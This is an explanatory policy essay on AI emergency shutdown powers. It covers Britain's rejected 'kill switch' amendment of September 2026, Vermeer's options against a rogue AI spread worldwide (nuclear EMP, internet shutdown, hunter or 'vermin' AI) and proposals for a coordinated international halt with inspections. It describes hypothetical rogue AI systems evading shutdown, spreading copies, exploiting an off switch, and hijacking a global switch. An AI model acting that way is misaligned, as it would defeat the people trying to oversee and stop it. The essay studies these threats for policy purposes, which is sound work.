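### The British dispute of September 2026

In early September, members of the House of Lords were pressing for the amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres and AI systems in an emergency. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had just resigned, warning that the race to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) was "gambling with our lives".

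The government rejected the proposal on September 11. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing them. Officials said they were still considering narrower measures.

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, helped Alex Sobel MP draft the original amendment. It argues that a state needs the power to shut down data centres in its own territory. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* mentions a post by Sobel titled "Britain is not sovereign without an AI kill switch".

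Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the forecast *AI 2027*, thought a British switch would do little to protect the country. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) quotes him as saying that people there would "still" be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US". On this view, a switch may be worth having, but American rules matter much more.

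The government's statement is true but has little bearing on Sobel's amendment, which was meant to stop a system in a British data centre during a catastrophe. Nobody expected the amendment to prevent development abroad. The statement is more relevant to the Lords version, which also covers foreign providers, because British officials could do little more than cut off British users.

The value of stopping only some of the machines depends on how the harm grows with their number. Suppose AI agents are attacking companies from 100 sites, five of them in Britain. Each site would cost $0.4 billion to shut down and, if the harm occurs, would cause $2 billion of damage (all figures are invented). Closing the five British sites would cost $2 billion and prevent $10 billion of damage, so it is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 20%. Closing all 100 would cost $40 billion and prevent $200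 billion of damage, so the threshold is the same. A partial shutdown is therefore as good value as a complete one, unless the agents can move their work to the other 95 sites.

If one surviving copy can do all the damage, however, closing the British sites would cost $2 billion and prevent almost none of it. But a faulty system that controls only Britain's power network might run only in Britain, in which case a British switch could end the whole emergency.

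Kokotajlo's emphasis on the United States is well supported, because most of the world's AI computing power is there. Britain also struggles to find out what the newest models can do. According to a Financial Times report cited by LBC, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, and offered it only to vetted American organisations.

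Most of the American rules that would protect Britain don't exist yet. Even with better laws, the US would need help from host countries if a developer lost control of machines abroad. A British off switch would be useful then, even if the US government made the decision to stop the system.

### What one country could do against an AI that has spread worldwide

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do alone if a rogue AI had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. Vermeer chose three measures that could conceivably work worldwide and at short notice, so he left out more local ones, such as cutting the power to particular data centres.

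One measure is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced by exploding a nuclear warhead in space. The pulse can induce high voltages in wires on the ground and destroy the electronics connected to them. Its electric field can reach 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. More powerful warheads hardly raise this peak. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the field to a tenth, which would leave about 50 volts in the same antenna. Vermeer thinks large data centres may be particularly well shielded, and says that nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

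A pulse this strong also covers a fairly small area. The warhead has to explode less than 100 kilometres up, and the field exceeds 75% of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take:

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 warheads

The explosions would have to be spaced out so the atmosphere could recover between them. They would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. The pulses could also wreck power grids that people would need in order to keep fighting the AI. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold. Cutting power to the machines would be a better choice if officials knew where they were.

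Shutting down the global internet would leave the rogue AI running but might stop it from spreading and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Routing:** the biggest network companies, known as Tier 1 providers, could withdraw all their routes at once, much as Egypt's providers did in 2011. But the US government would need control of nearly all the Tier 1 providers, most of which are probably based abroad.
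- **Domain names:** the domain name system (DNS) translates names such as a newspaper's web address into the numerical addresses that computers use. It depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the US, so Vermeer thinks this may be easier. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, once stored copies of the records had expired. But an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
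- **Physical connections:** workers could disconnect internet exchange points and undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private fibre would still work.

Any of these would interrupt payments, emergency services and industrial control systems. The DNS option could easily harm people more than it hinders the AI, since people rely on domain names and software can work without them. Someone would still have to remove the AI from every infected machine, without using the internet to organise the work.

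The remaining measure is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Their designers could build in an off switch, but the rogue AI might find it and use it. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. The hunter would have the advantage of running on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. However, a hunter independent enough to win might itself escape human control, and a tightly restricted one might lose.

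Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two measures, though they are still highly speculative. He suggests a government could combine all three, starting with AI tools, then restricting the internet, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. This order makes sense because the hunting programs would need the internet to reach their targets.

Vermeer's pessimism about these measures doesn't apply to ordinary shutdowns, which he deliberately left out and which may still work if the host countries cooperate. He also concludes that countries that had planned together could respond with many local and national measures at once, without having to rely on one country's drastic action.

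### Proposals for a coordinated halt

Barnett and Scher want states to prepare for more than emergencies by building an "Off Switch" that would let a legitimate authority, such as the UN Security Council or a coalition of states, halt dangerous AI development and use worldwide. Governments would first deal with any immediate threat, then pause the most advanced work for months or years, and finally agree on a moratorium, which could last decades and would end when researchers could justify confidence that development was safe. States could build the Off Switch now without agreeing on whether they would ever use it.

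The United States could pause first and use its lead to negotiate. This would show other countries that it took the danger seriously enough to accept a real disadvantage. But if American companies were nine months ahead and the talks took two years, Chinese companies could catch up 15 months before there was an agreement. Barnett and Scher expect that if the US lead were small, both countries would have to stop at the same time.

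States have given up dangerous technologies before. The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Barnett and Scher admit that neither is a close match. States usually lost little in the short term by giving up those technologies, while AI may be enormously valuable to companies and armies right up to the halt. AI data centres also have many harmless uses, so inspectors couldn't simply count them.

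Each state would have to check several things about the others:

- that known data centres were not training or running banned systems;
- that nobody had a large hidden cluster;
- that new chips were not going to unregistered sites;
- that developers were protecting their model weights and secret training methods from theft.

Satellite images and chip tracking can help find hidden clusters, but it is harder to check what a known cluster is doing, especially if its owner has commercial secrets or it is inside a military base. If monitoring raised suspicions, inspectors could visit the site or examine its logs. They would also have to watch more sites as algorithms improved. Much work remains, and Barnett and Scher list about 400 open research questions.

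### Why a state might cheat

Suppose a state would gain *G* by secretly completing a banned project and lose *L* if others caught it in time. If *d* is the probability that they would, cheating pays on average when

(1 − *d*) × *G* > *d* × *L*

To deter a state from cheating, the others need a detection probability above *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*), where *G* is the state's gain from cheating and *L* is its loss if punished. With invented values of 100 for the gain and 50 for the loss, they must catch more than two cheats in three. If the loss is 300, they must catch more than one in four. Severe penalties can therefore make up for weak inspections, but it is hard to threaten a nuclear power with them credibly.

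The calculation assumes that the finished system would be worth having. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, disputes this in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban. If every leader believed this, *G* would be negative and nobody would want to cheat. But a leader who trusts their own scientists to control the system may still think it worth having. Other leaders might suspect this and start their own secret projects, even if they believed the technology was dangerous. Persuading governments of the danger is therefore as important to a halt as inspecting data centres.

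States could also hold each other back without a treaty, by threatening to sabotage any project that went too far. Barnett and Scher doubt that this would be stable, because each side would have to see the other's progress clearly and be able to strike before its rival gained a decisive advantage. They rate the risk of war as high under mutual sabotage and low under an agreed halt. These ratings are their own judgement, and a halt could also lead to conflict if states used force against a suspected violator.

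### The case against a halt

In April 2026, the British minister Liz Kendall called pausing AI a "double betrayal". She said it would signal to the world that Britain was closed to new ideas and opportunities, according to The European's *Britain must shape AI future*. This is a strong objection to a pause in Britain alone, which could drive companies away without making AI much safer. Under a worldwide halt, no country would lose business to its rivals, but everyone would wait longer for advances in medicine and science. Barnett and Scher also list slower benefits as a drawback of their plan.

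In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's leader, Miotti, argues for a narrower ban that would prohibit only superintelligence and let other AI development continue, including for defence. This would have a lower economic cost than a broad halt but would be harder to check, because companies would keep building and using huge clusters, and inspectors would have to tell permitted work from banned work on the same machines.

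Opponents of a halt can also argue that whoever controlled a worldwide switch could use it to suppress a rival country or a political opponent. Barnett and Scher acknowledge some risk of authoritarian abuse, and that hackers or an AI system might try to take over the switch. They hope that shared control and equal obligations for all members would limit the danger.

A halt might also break down after a few years. Developers could then use all the chips and better algorithms that had accumulated, and AI capabilities might jump. Stopping chip production during the halt would make the jump smaller, but it would also hurt the many industries that use the same chips.

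In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States take a different approach by making the AI industry and its infrastructure more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whatever the pace of progress. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The strategy's great advantage is that it doesn't require China's consent. It seems best suited to defending against attacks by other states, and it is less clear that resilience would be enough against a system that nobody could control.

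Some AI companies want to slow development without halting it. In a November essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed laws that would require independent testing and manage the pace of the most advanced work, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Miotti had dismissed such ideas in September, arguing that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. This overstates the case, because a slower pace would at least give governments more time to set up the inspections that his proposed ban needs.

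### Diplomacy in late 2026

In the autumn, 20 countries and the European Union called for measures to control the most advanced models. Norway and Finland led the group, which also included Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that Britain did not sign and that the members were all arguably middle powers. The United States and China host about 82% of recently added AI computing power, which a halt without them would not cover.

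Britain has since made AI the main goal of its G20 presidency in 2027. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester compact", which he hopes the world's largest economies will sign. One of its four safeguards would keep humans in control of AI systems and able to intervene when something goes wrong. The others cover transparency, independent assessment and public benefit, so the compact would not halt AI. But it would commit signatories to having some ability to intervene, which Britain would struggle to achieve without a power like the one its government rejected in September.

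Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the US and China. President Trump has dismissed international guardrails, and in September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Leaders are due to meet in Manchester on November 27 and 28, 2027. If the world's AI computing power keeps doubling every nine months, there will be about two and a half times as much of it by then.
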